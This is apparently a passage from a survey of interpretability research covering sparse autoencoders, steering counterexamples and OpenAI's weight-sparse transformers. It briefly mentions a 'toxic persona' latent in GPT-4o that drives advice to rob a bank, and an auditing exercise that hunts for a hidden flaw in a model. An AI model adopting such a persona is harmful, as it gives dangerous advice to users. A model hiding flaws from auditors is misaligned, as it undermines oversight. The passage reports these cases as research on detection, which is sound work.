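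Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of several disappointing results, including other groups' work on steering and on removing knowledge from models, but they did not conclude that the method was useless. Steering results have remained poor in some settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for making a Llama model answer in a chosen language, in which a direction found by subtracting average activations scored 84.5 and the same calculation with latents scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, though, so the sparse autoencoder may not be responsible for the whole gap.

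### Known and unknown concepts

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that these classifier tests don't measure whether a dictionary has found the model's concepts. Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that cope better with unfamiliar data. The tests rely on the assumption that a rule based on a few sensible concepts will generalise better than one based on the whole activation, which could be false for reasons unrelated to autoencoders. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable but a large gap suggested the dictionary lacked the right concepts.

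Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend sparse autoencoders more broadly in *Position*. They argue that most of the negative results concern tasks where the researcher starts with a concept, such as finding texts about basketball or making a model more flattering. Labelled examples and ordinary prompts already work well for these tasks. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, because they supply a long list of precise candidates.

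The best evidence that sparse autoencoders are useful in practice is a method for generating hypotheses about text. It trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, selects latents that predict an outcome such as how many people click on a headline, and has a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to compare two versions of a model, and found that the larger version was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. In data on which chatbot answers people prefer, latents showed that toxic answers often won and answers stressing environmental sustainability often lost.

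Discovery also doesn't require reliable latents. A latent for headlines about protests that misses 40% of them would be a bad classifier, but researchers could still use it to form the hypothesis that such headlines attract more clicks. They could then label the headlines directly and test this hypothesis without using the latent again.

The persona study fits this account well. Wang and colleagues knew the model misbehaved, but they didn't start out looking for a toxic character. DeepMind's question-mark latent is another example.

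However, discovery methods also need strong comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues first used a latent to find that a well-known grammar dataset had many wrong labels, then found that logistic regression revealed the same problem. In an exercise Marks cites, teams looked for a hidden flaw in a model, and searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using a sparse autoencoder. The headline study included such comparisons, so it supports the defence better than examples in which nobody tried another method.

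### What a dictionary at one layer leaves out

Even a correct and useful latent describes the model at only one point, as OpenAI acknowledged when it released the GPT-4 dictionary. For example, the toxic persona latent shows that GPT-4o represents something like a villain in its middle layers, but not how earlier layers compute that representation from the prompt or how later layers use it to produce advice to rob a bank.

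Steering only partly makes up for it, because a push along a direction can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which is roughly as follows. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 1 for French text and 0 for English, but it has no effect on the later layers. A second coordinate is always 0, but changing it would affect the later layers. French text is then (1, 0) and English text is (0, 0).

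The diagonal direction combines the two coordinates equally. It distinguishes French from English, so it looks like a language feature. If a researcher gives the English activation the French value along this direction, the activation becomes (0.5, 0.5). The second coordinate is no longer zero, and the output changes. The experiment succeeds even though the unmodified model never uses this direction to tell the languages apart.

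### Weight-sparse transformers

In November 2025 OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025), which describes a different approach: training small language models that are easier to understand from the start. Leo Gao had also led the 2024 autoencoder work. A sparse autoencoder limits how many latents are active but doesn't change the tangled connections inside the model it is used to study. The new method trains models with most of those connections removed.

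The models are similar in design to GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. After every training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually keeps fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes it hard to spread a concept over many neurons.

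To measure the benefit, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it while everything else was fixed at its average activation. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

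The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers confirmed that the model fails on longer lists, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. This failure could not have been predicted from a latent labelled "nested list", because it comes from how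 the model calculates the depth.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which was not true of the ordinary model used for comparison.

Weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues say these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still a challenge. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and a complement to the analysis of ordinary models.

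Applying the method to an existing model such as GPT-4 would require a weight-sparse model that does the same computation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues have preliminary results with "bridges", which translate between the activations of an ordinary model and those of a sparse one before each attention and MLP step. The training loss penalizes changes in the predictions when part of the computation runs in one model and part in the other. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, with a TopK-style encoder and a linear decoder, but its latents are the activations of the sparse model, whose connections people can trace.
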